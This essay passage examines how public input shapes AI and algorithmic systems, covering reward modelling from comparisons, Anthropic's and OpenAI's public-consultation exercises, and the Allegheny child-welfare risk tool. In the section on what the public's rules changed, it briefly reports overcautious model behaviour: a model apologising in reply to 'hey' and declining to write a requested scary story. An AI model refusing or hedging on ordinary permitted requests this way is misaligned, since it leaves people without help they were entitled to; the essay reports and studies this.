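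The commission could only advise, and it observed that countries were already moving towards licensing. But it could state a condition under which the answer would be no, which the players of the Moral Machine could not do no matter how many voted.

### What a comparison can teach a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to give each answer a score, or reward. The usual assumption about how rewards relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

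P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Nothing but the difference counts. If we add the same constant c to both rewards, it cancels:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

Comparisons therefore cannot show whether people thought both answers excellent or both dreadful, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

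The level of the rewards also has no effect on the chatbot that results. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method of training a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them is some f(x), an amount that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences, which they describe as a well-known problem of under-specification. They also lead to the same optimal chatbot. Standard training rewards the chatbot for its answers and penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as. The best solution gives answer y the probability

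π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same f(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(f(x)/β), so the chatbot's behaviour does not change. If every possible answer to a prompt is bad, the chatbot still gives one of them.

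Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero for every prompt. This doesn't harm training, but the average answer then scores zero whether people love it or hate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against interpreting a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. A developer who reports that a chatbot's reward rose in training has evidence that its answers improved in the raters' judgment, but not that the raters found them acceptable, let alone that they wanted the chatbot.

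### Adding "neither"

Suppose that people may also answer "neither", and that this option is worth 0. The multinomial logit model extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, and under it

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

where the 1s are e^0, the contribution of "neither". The table compares two pairs of answers. The rewards in the second pair are lower by exactly 10.

| Rewards of A and B | A preferred to B, with no third option | A chosen | B chosen | "Neither" chosen |
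|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| −8 and −9 | 73% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.95% |

The two cases would produce identical data without the third option, which reveals that most people are satisfied with one pair of answers and almost everybody rejects the other pair.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, built a reward model on this principle. Its reward measures how much more likely people are to choose an answer than to reject everything on offer, so a positive number means "good enough". They wanted to improve best-of-N sampling, in which a system writes several answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward, even when all of them are poor. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, a version that held back answers below a threshold reduced such failures by 70%. A customer-service chatbot could use the same method to decide when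 to pass a query to a human.

The exact percentages depend on the logit model's strong assumption that "neither" takes votes from A and B in proportion to their shares, so that among people who still pick an answer, 73% pick A in both rows. Real people may behave differently. For example, those who reject both answers might mostly have picked B if forced to choose. Rho and Lee regard the assumption as a tolerable approximation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found a related failure in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. Votes between two versions of the same model were more one-sided than the models' overall scores implied. Based on those scores, one version should have won 55% of the time, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes. But whatever model we use, a choice between A and B cannot show whether the person would have rejected both.

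### What raters can refuse

Raters can sometimes say no within an ordinary comparison, because one of the answers may be a refusal. If a user asks for help with a scam, for example, raters can prefer an answer that declines over one that helps. With enough such examples, the chatbot learns to turn down similar requests, and companies also write rules about when it should do so. Raters therefore have real influence over how the chatbot handles individual requests, but not over whether it is released.

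Raters also need to see the relevant requests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA published for training reward models. The researchers removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers before anyone rated them. There are good reasons to spare raters such material, but without it the ratings in this dataset cannot teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

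### How developers collect preferences now

Developers have many alternatives to asking people to choose between two answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rankings of several answers, numerical ratings, annotations for particular rules, and written critiques. According to the book, pairs remain common because they are simple and fit the usual probability models. Projects differ in whether people can reject both answers and in how they handle those rejections.

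The NVIDIA project let raters reject both responses. Three to five people judged each pair, and each could choose one of six degrees of preference or "Neither response is valid". If even one person chose the latter, Wang and colleagues deleted the pair. This is defensible, since ranking two invalid answers may teach a reward model little, but it means the model learns nothing from the rejections.

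*CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents that operate computers, lets people judge both agents unacceptable. It records this judgement under a separate label but counts it as a tie when calculating the ratings. This is logical, because the judgement expresses no preference between the two, but it means that two agents that both fail badly each receive the same half point as two that do equally well.

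Other projects give annotators fewer options. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could call two answers "about the same" but could not reject both. The 16 annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) could not even declare a tie, and a majority vote among at least three people settled the doubtful cases. By contrast, *PairPref* (2026) asked two annotators to check 400 situations and mark every acceptable reply. Both found no acceptable reply in 20 of the situations, and at least one found none in 46, though a forced choice between the replies would still have produced a winner in each.

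A forced answer may not express any opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review six decades of research on people who answer survey questions without having a view, and note that results shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know". When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data on chatbots, the majority verdict on what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test of consistency in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. They worry more about questions of value, where somebody might also want to reject the terms of the question.

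Recruiting a wider range of people does not solve this problem. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) came from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to follow their own opinions rather than someone else's criteria. It includes a wider range of people's preferences, but those preferences are still about a chatbot's answers.

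Absolute ratings look like a more promising remedy, because a person who rates both answers one out of five has recorded that both are poor. Ratings also need not make the reward model worse. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used two versions of the same NVIDIA data and found that models trained on ratings did much better than models trained on comparisons.

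Absolute judgements are hard to compare over time because people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could mark both answers as bad, and did so about 17% of the time. The share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, even though the models being judged had not changed. It also rose among returning voters, so harsher newcomers cannot fully explain the increase. The rankings were much steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

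Chen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people had come to expect more after using better chatbots elsewhere. In the worked example, the value of "neither" would then be rising gradually above 0. The change can be corrected for because it affected all the models in much the same way. By comparing each model with other unchanged models in the same month, Chen and colleagues reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An approval rate therefore needs a date and a point of comparison, and a rate from 2023 is weak evidence of what people would accept today.

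The website, now called Arena, ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model and shares data with the companies that make them. Companies can also test unreleased models there under codenames. Arena's *FAQ* tells users that their voice can "directly influence which models move forward". This is fair when a company is choosing between versions of a product, but users have no vote on whether it should release any of them. More "both are bad" votes would not change this. A user who believes that chatbots should not counsel teenagers at all can press that button, but the company will see two unsatisfactory answers, and the natural response is to produce better ones.

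## Public input into chatbot rules: what people were asked to decide

A person who picks one chatbot answer over another never has to say what rule the chatbot should follow. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to involve the public more directly. Anthropic let about a thousand Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the winning rules. OpenAI paid outside teams to design democratic procedures. It later asked people in 19 countries to rank answers and give their reasons, and used their responses to revise its rulebook. Because participants could now use their own words, one of them could in principle have written that the chatbot should not exist.

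### A constitution written by vote

Anthropic has trained its chatbot, Claude, with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and a grader model picks which of two possible responses better fits a principle. Training uses these choices much as RLHF uses human comparisons. In 2023, Anthropic's employees wrote Claude's constitution. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), its post about the public-input experiment, that this gave it an "outsized role" in selecting the chatbot's values.

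Its partner in the experiment was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tests ways for the public to steer technology. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily by race, which the company's tools did not track. Recruits also had to have read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month, because pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic statements. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never read about it or discuss it, so the filter probably excluded more of the public than that figure suggests.

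Participants saw the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The organisers introduced themselves as AI researchers designing a new chatbot and said its behaviour should match public values because it "will be widely used" and could affect people a great deal. They promised voters "a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". The invitation presented the chatbot's existence and wide use as settled and offered people a say in its behaviour.

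People voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on statements in Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions. After 30 votes, they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 examples to start with, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and all 21 were about how the AI should behave. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

### From statements to training principles

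The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible, and those about the product's capabilities rather than values. Where possible, the moderators reworded a statement instead of deleting it. They kept 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

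Polis then divided the voters into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. To find statements that both groups liked, the researchers multiplied the two rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its group-aware consensus (GAC) score is 0.72, which would have narrowly missed the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose this cut-off to obtain 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they feared that a longer or shorter list might disrupt the training.

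They then merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction to the grader. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. It emphasized impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did.

The rewriting sometimes changed what a statement was about. One submission was that AI "should only be used as a tool for good", which would limit what people may use AI for. The researchers merged it with two statements about the AI being good and contributing to the good of humans. This became part of an instruction to choose the response that is "most oriented towards the good", which is a standard for comparing answers.

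### Could anyone have voted against the chatbot?

Participants could have typed "Do not build this". Neither Huang and colleagues nor Anthropic reports that anyone did, so we can only infer how the moderators would have responded from how they treated other statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because acting on it would have required "mechanisms beyond changing the AI's constitution". A decision not to build the chatbot would also require such a mechanism. The moderators also removed a statement that people with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI. If they considered rules about who may use a chatbot out of scope, they would very likely have removed a rule that nobody may use it.

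The moderators let participants vote on the statement "AI should not give advice", although a chatbot that obeyed it would be of little use. Participants could therefore vote for severe restrictions on the chatbot. Too few agreed with this statement for it to pass, which suggests that most of them wanted a fairly capable chatbot.

Even if a statement against building the chatbot had reached the ballot, it would have needed support from about 85% of each group. The group-aware score protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but not one spread across both groups. With enough support, the statement would still have been unusable once rewritten as a principle, because the grader always chooses one of two responses and cannot apply a principle that there should be no responses.

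The organisers had practical reasons for most of these choices. They were testing whether they could train a model on rules from the public, so they had no use for rules that couldn't be used in training. As a result, participants did not have the option of deciding that the model should not be built.

### What the public's rules changed

The researchers trained two small models that were identical except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. They scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of a standard bias test, particularly on disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred Anthropic's model for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.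 Huang and colleagues call the harmlessness difference only just significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

The public's rules also had effects that few voters could have foreseen. One rule was "Choose the response that is least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's told one. The public's model was also more willing to explain why the moon landings were real, but it declined more often to give political opinions. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution, so these examples are only suggestive.

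Early versions of the models were so cautious that one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses. Anthropic doubted that outsiders could have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers, so the participants' influence depended on the company's expertise as well as its goodwill. Their input later had a small effect on the product. In the model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, Anthropic reported adding a principle from its public-input work about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

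Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how much people agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. They suggested that participation might cross partisan divides and that broad consensus was crucial to the legitimacy of such efforts.

Some of this consensus may have come from the wording. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 free-text answers from PRISM, a dataset about people's chatbot preferences that covers 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most popular request, but only 49% of people mentioned it, and fewer than a quarter mentioned most other values. Those who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it involves. Some asked for sourced claims, others for expert opinion or unpopular views. Almost everybody can therefore agree that an AI should tell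 the truth while expecting different answers from it. People directly contradicted one another on guardrails and on how human a chatbot should seem.

These findings are also approximate. The answers averaged 40 words, and two people who independently classified a sample of them agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The survey asked people to imagine "instructing an AI language model how to behave". Free text let them include conditions and exceptions that a comparison cannot record, but anyone who did not want such a model still had to imagine instructing one.

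### OpenAI's grants and rankings

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically "what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds defined by the law". Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report (Businessworld, *OpenAI to award ten $100,000 grants for AI governance ideas*). Nearly 1,000 applicants competed (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*).

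SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI restricted the grants to model behaviour and encouraged questions that needed more than a yes-or-no answer. This was sensible if the aim was to write detailed rules, but "Should this system exist?" is a yes-or-no question, at least at first. OpenAI did recognise that democratic oversight might also help with other matters, such as usage guidelines and economic effects.

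A separate pilot, run by the Collective Intelligence Project in June 2023, came closer to the question of release. It asked members of the US public which risks of AI worried them most. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, their answers were meant to inform the tests that models undergo and the criteria for releasing them. Such criteria can prevent a release if a company follows them. However, the recommendations in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* mostly assumed that systems would be deployed. They included monitoring effects after deployment, testing for overreliance and sharing data on how people use the systems. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience" and wrote a response, but this role only required it to listen to the recommendations, and it did not have to follow them.

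In 2025 OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people took part, a third of them in the United States, and that all could read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For every prompt, they ranked four answers that OpenAI had prepared, explained the ranking and wrote their own criteria. They did not read the Model Spec itself.

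OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. It said that participants "largely agree with the Spec", which is a generous reading because they had endorsed particular answers without seeing the document. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, which may have raised agreement.

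Where people and the *Model Spec* disagreed, researchers and an AI model drafted possible changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. One adopted change concerned political content. OpenAI had already allowed persuasive material that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* adds that this applies "regardless of the political topic", including content about a specific politician, party or campaign.

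OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), both summaries by AI vendors, describe two popular proposals to loosen restrictions that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the models to write political messages tailored to individuals or groups, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass manipulation. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had better safeguards.

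The participants' advice was not binding. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes at the higher, more fundamental levels. OpenAI also never asked participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant.

### How much power, and over what

City planners had a similar argument in the 1960s, when US anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes began to require public participation. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the federal government on the subject, sorted the results into eight rungs in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969):

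| Group | Rungs, from lowest to highest | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Receive persuasion or treatment presented as participation |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Hear and be heard, and at most advise |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate, decide or govern |

Arnstein argued that unless participation redistributes power, it lets those in charge claim that they considered all sides while leaving the outcome much as it was. Participation of this kind is very close to ratifying decisions that those in charge have already made.

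On Arnstein's ladder, OpenAI's 2025 exercise fits placation, where people advise and the organisation judges whether the advice is acceptable. Anthropic's experiment is harder to place. It resembles delegated power because, once the moderators had finished, votes and a formula determined the content of the constitution, including principles that the company would not have written. But the participants controlled only the rules for an experimental model, and Anthropic remained free to ignore those rules in its products. The ladder measures how much power people have over a decision but not how important the decision is. Residents could have complete control over the colour of a motorway bridge and still have had no say in the city's decision to demolish their homes for the road.

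*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation is work when people supply data or labels, often unpaid or even unknowingly. It is consultation when designers ask for opinions at particular moments, and justice when affected people have a lasting partnership with a real share of power. Participation washing blurs these differences. OpenAI's exercise was work as well as consultation, because OpenAI published the participants' rankings as a dataset that other developers can use. Neither company's exercise created the kind of lasting partnership that counts as justice.

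In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn that powerful organisations can co-opt participation, gaining legitimacy from a process they still control. They also distinguish participation from mere inclusion. For example, chatbots learn from text written by millions of people who have no say in what developers make from it.

The most serious difficulty for the chatbot exercises may be scale. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Harini Suresh and colleagues argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a general-purpose model that companies adapt for many different tasks, because participation works best when people know the setting. They recommend moving much of this participation closer to actual uses. People in one field, such as clinical care or journalism, could develop shared data and rules for that field, and the communities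 affected by a particular application could help decide how it works.

This criticism applies well to Anthropic's experiment. Participants learned that the chatbot would hold conversations, write code and essays, and help with scientific research. That description is too general for anyone to judge whether the chatbot should, say, mark school essays or advise patients. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a similar argument. It describes alignment as a way for institutions to shape models in their own image and so centralise their power, and proposes giving communities control over alignment for their own uses. If either proposal succeeded, people who know what a task involves would at least get to consider whether to use AI for it.

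### What a thousand people can authorise

The best defence of these exercises is that a chatbot's rules of behaviour matter a great deal once millions of people use it, and the alternative was to let employees write them. The public's constitution reduced measured bias without making the model less capable. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input into how models behave is crucial because generative AI is already changing how people work and communicate. If nobody asked the public how chatbots should behave until the question of whether to build them was settled, people outside the companies would, for now, have no say in either.

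A thousand survey participants also should not be able to veto a product. Nobody elected them, they spent a short time on the task, and in Anthropic's case all of them were Americans, although people elsewhere would use the chatbot too. Binding advice is not always safer, either. If OpenAI's participants had had the final word, its models might now be writing political messages aimed at individual voters. Participants judged each answer separately and could not easily see what would happen if millions of people made the same request.

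But a group with no mandate to reject a product can't approve one either. The defence also does not explain why the question was missing, since asking people for their opinion does not give them a veto. A truly random sample of 1,002 people can estimate national opinion to within about three percentage points. People can also say no in a non-binding consultation, as welfare recipients in Amsterdam did when the city consulted them about a fraud-detection model.

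Huang and colleagues tried to avoid implying that their participants spoke for the American public, and took seriously the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy or public will". They also warned that their method might distract from the need for public input into organisational and governance decisions, or that people might wrongly think it suitable for those decisions. These statements make it hard to argue that they were ethics washing.

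Others have made larger claims for these exercises. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, presents the public constitution as pointing "toward a more democratic and participatory kind of AI alignment", which is strictly speaking accurate as a description of alignment, though the paper cautions that the process involves a kind of majority rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* goes further and says that mechanisms like collective alignment "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". OpenAI had asked people to rank four answers to a prompt, which gave them some influence over how its models respond but none over where schools, employers or governments use them. Using a narrow consultation to support a much wider claim is how ratification begins, even if OpenAI meant the statement as an aspiration.

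### Putting the use itself to a vote

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose extending collective choice beyond a model's behaviour to its data, objectives and infrastructure. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a decision. They identify points in an AI system's development at which the public could decide something, such as data selection and the final decision to deploy. The first is "authorisation for the use case", which addresses the missing question of whether anyone should develop and deploy AI for a given purpose at all.

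The simplest form of authorisation is a yes-or-no vote before development begins. Bachmann and colleagues focus on a conditional version, in which people set requirements that the finished system must meet. For a system that filters job applications, they might say how much bias they would tolerate. People would vote on which measures to use, and the median of their answers could set the threshold for each, so a few extreme answers would have little influence.

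Suppose four people would accept a gap of at most 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points respectively between groups' error rates, and a fifth would not accept the system at any level. If we count "never" as the strictest threshold, the median is 3 points, and a system that meets it goes ahead over the fifth person's objection. If three of the five say "never", the median is "never" and nobody builds the system. Taking the median can therefore respect a majority's refusal, provided the organisers let people answer "never". If the form accepts only numbers, people who would refuse any such system must name a level of bias they could accept.

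Bachmann and colleagues also propose a test of whether consultation has made a system's output worse. They compare the output when the system takes people's preferences into account with the output when it ignores them. If everyone, or a majority, prefers the output that ignores their preferences, something has gone wrong. But the test compares only outputs, so it cannot show whether people had any influence over the decision to have a system.

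The proposal is deliberately theoretical. Bachmann and colleagues describe the thresholds as binding but design no institution to enforce them, and they have not tested the method on real people. They exclude the company that controls a system from the voters because it ultimately decides what the system does. They also assume that every application of a general-purpose model needs its own authorisation. A chatbot with hundreds of uses would then need hundreds of votes, and somebody would first have to decide which uses were important enough to vote on.

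## Child-welfare risk scores: asking how, then asking whether

Child-welfare agencies in several US states use statistical models to help decide which families to investigate for neglect or abuse. Such a model has a single task, unlike a general-purpose chatbot, and many parents and social workers know from experience what an investigation involves. Researchers have asked these people how a risk score could be fair. In a later study, some of the same researchers asked them whether agencies should use one at all.

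### From a phone call to a score

The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call it the first automated predictive model to aid decisions in child protection. The process starts when someone, such as a teacher or relative, reports a concern about a child:

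1. State staff classify the report. The law obliges the county to investigate allegations of abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect.
2. A call screener gathers details from the caller and looks up county records on the people involved.
3. The screener runs the tool, which gives each child a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 and displays only the highest.
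4. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

The score estimates the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the data come from 21 sources, including child-protection records, publicly funded mental-health and addiction services, and the county jail. The model leaves out race, but the department acknowledges that some other factors correlate with it.

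If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. Supervisors often give that approval. Under the first version of the tool, which was used until November 2018, they ordered investigations for 61% of the referrals in the "mandatory" category and 31% of those with low scores. Investigators never see the score.

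The department puts the tool's accuracy at launch at 70%, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This does not mean that 70% of its predictions were right. If we pick one child whom a court later removed and one whom it did not, both at random, then

AUC = P(the removed child has the higher score)

with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The tool therefore ranked about three pairs in ten the wrong way round.

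### Meetings and an ethics review

In 2014 the county invited bids to design and implement decision-support tools and predictive analytics, so it had chosen the kind of solution before it consulted outsiders. It then held six meetings. At the first three, funders and other outside stakeholders gave feedback. The last three were open, and the department invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far and the timetable.

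The department describes these meetings under the question of whether the community was involved in the decision to use the tool. But *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the department commissioned, describes community meetings that informed people about "the County's decision to implement" predictive modelling. Attendees generally found the presentations encouraging. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, these meetings count as informing, with some consultation. Slides on the county's process in AISP's *Ethical considerations in predictive analytics* (2019) list "Commitment to Implement" first among the "process non-negotiables", ahead of ethical review and stakeholder input. The phrase may only mean that an agency should not commission a model it does not intend to use, but it leaves little room for consultation to end in rejecting the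 model.

The county also asked two outside scholars, Eileen Gambrill from Berkeley and Tim Dare from the University of Auckland, to review the ethics of the plan before the launch. Their report, *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), appeared in April 2017. Their central argument is that screeners must decide which families to investigate with or without a tool, and every method makes mistakes, so the county should prefer the one that makes the fewest. They judged predictive models more accurate than checklists or experienced professionals. They also approved of scoring families only after someone reports them, rather than at every child's birth, because a report gives some reason to look at a family's records.

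Dare and Gambrill concluded that the tool was "ethically appropriate", subject to recommendations about training, monitoring, effective services and adequate funding. They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument. So they did consider not building the tool, but the alternative they had in mind was screening by other means. They did not ask whether the county would do better to spend the money on something else, such as housing or smaller caseloads.

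Their answer on race also relied on a disputable premise. They recognised that biased reporting could distort the records, as biased stop-and-search distorts police data, but thought this mattered less in child protection because a high score leads to further inquiry and help, not punishment. Many parents would later reject that description of an investigation.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) quoted a statement by the reviewers, Dare and Gambrill, that not using the most accurate measure would itself raise ethical issues. The department adopted several of their recommendations, such as staff training and restricted access to scores. But it dismissed consent and privacy as concerns, although the reviewers had asked for protocols on using information about relatives who were not the main subject of a report. The county's current webpage,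 *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still cites the favourable conclusion but omits its conditions.

### Asking what would be fair

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 people about a simplified version of the Allegheny tool. Eight were social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents recruited through social media and parent groups. In video calls of about 90 minutes, they explored invented cases modelled on the county's data, which the tool had labelled high or low risk. The interviewers asked whether a fair tool should meet each of three standards:

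- **Unawareness:** the model does not use a sensitive attribute, such as race.
- **Statistical parity:** it labels the same share of each group high risk.
- **Equalised odds:** it has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group.

Equalised odds and statistical parity can conflict. Suppose courts would remove 20% of the children in one group and 10% in another. If a tool correctly flags 70% of those children in each group, and wrongly flags 20% of the others, it satisfies equalised odds. But it flags 30% of the first group and 25% of the second as high risk, so it fails statistical parity.

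The interviewers asked about five attributes: family race, use of public assistance, the alleged perpetrator's gender, and the child's age and gender. Participants favoured equalised odds 66.7% of the time, statistical parity 43.3% and unawareness 41.7%. They agreed unanimously on only one of the 14 pairs of cases they compared. Some participants took the questions to be about what a fair tool must achieve, and others about what would be enough to make it fair, so the percentages are only a rough guide to their views.

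For each pair, participants could put one case ahead of the other, ask for equal treatment, say they had no opinion or say they were uncomfortable answering. They could not say that the county should score neither family. Even equalised odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If courts are too ready to remove children from one group, a tool can satisfy equalised odds by predicting those removals as accurately as it predicts removals from other groups.

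Cheng and colleagues hoped that their method, alongside community engagement and evaluation, would contribute to tools with "meaningful legitimacy". They treated fairness as something stakeholders should be heard on, but an agency could not learn from the interviews whether those stakeholders wanted the tool.

### Asking whether to use a score

Four of the same researchers took part in a study that did ask whether such systems should be built. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly child-welfare workers and parents whom agencies had investigated. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. The workshops covered predictive models across the United States, not the Allegheny tool in particular, and the researchers worked independently of any agency.

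After a short explanation of the models, participants discussed what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, how its workers should behave, and the pros and cons of predictive models. They then proposed changes to the models or to child welfare generally. In a survey, 19 of 32 respondents disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. One person trusted agencies to make unbiased decisions, and 26 did not.

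Parents described investigations as surveillance and punishment. One recalled caseworkers stripping her child and searching her cabinets. Another had called a domestic-violence hotline, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. Participants also objected to how the models use records. A model counts a family's six previous cases as a sign of risk, but the head of a private agency argued that they show six occasions when the system failed to help.

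The participants' low-tech and no-tech alternatives included:

- better hiring, training and pay, smaller caseloads, and decisions by teams rather than individuals;
- changes to laws, including those that require professionals such as teachers to report suspected maltreatment;
- giving money directly to families instead of spending it on models or agency services;
- checklists and structured guides for caseworkers, although others said that workers manipulate checklists to get the result they want;
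- abolishing the child-welfare system, which some workers supported but several highly critical parents opposed.

These proposals would need evaluation too. The Allegheny tool cost $1,185,424 to develop and evaluate. That is about $100 for each of the 11,751 reports that the county was not required to investigate in 2017, too little to pay for much housing. Smaller caseloads might do more for children, but they would also cost more, and staff would still have to decide which families to visit.

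Some participants thought that predictive models could reduce individual workers' biases while larger reforms were under way. Two wanted to abolish the agencies but keep the tools. Stapleton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that agencies should not use predictive risk models at all.

### What the comparison can show

The two studies differed in too many ways to show that people accept the score when asked how it should work and reject it when asked whether it should exist. Cheng and colleagues interviewed mostly students and showed each of them a tool on a screen. Stapleton and colleagues recruited many parents through an organisation for people affected by the system, and held group discussions about a whole institution. The students might also have opposed the tool if they had been asked whether it should exist.

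Stapleton and colleagues gave participants almost the same survey before and after each workshop, and opinions did not change significantly. The results suggest that the opposition existed before the workshops and that much of it came from the participants' experience.

The second study contains the best evidence that the question matters. Many participants who opposed the models also suggested ways to make them less harmful, such as leaving out postcodes, testing for racial bias and including data on how agencies behave. A researcher who had asked only for such suggestions could have collected useful design ideas without learning that these participants opposed the models. To measure the effect of the question properly, researchers would have to assign similar people at random to different versions, as Bigman and Gray did with the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

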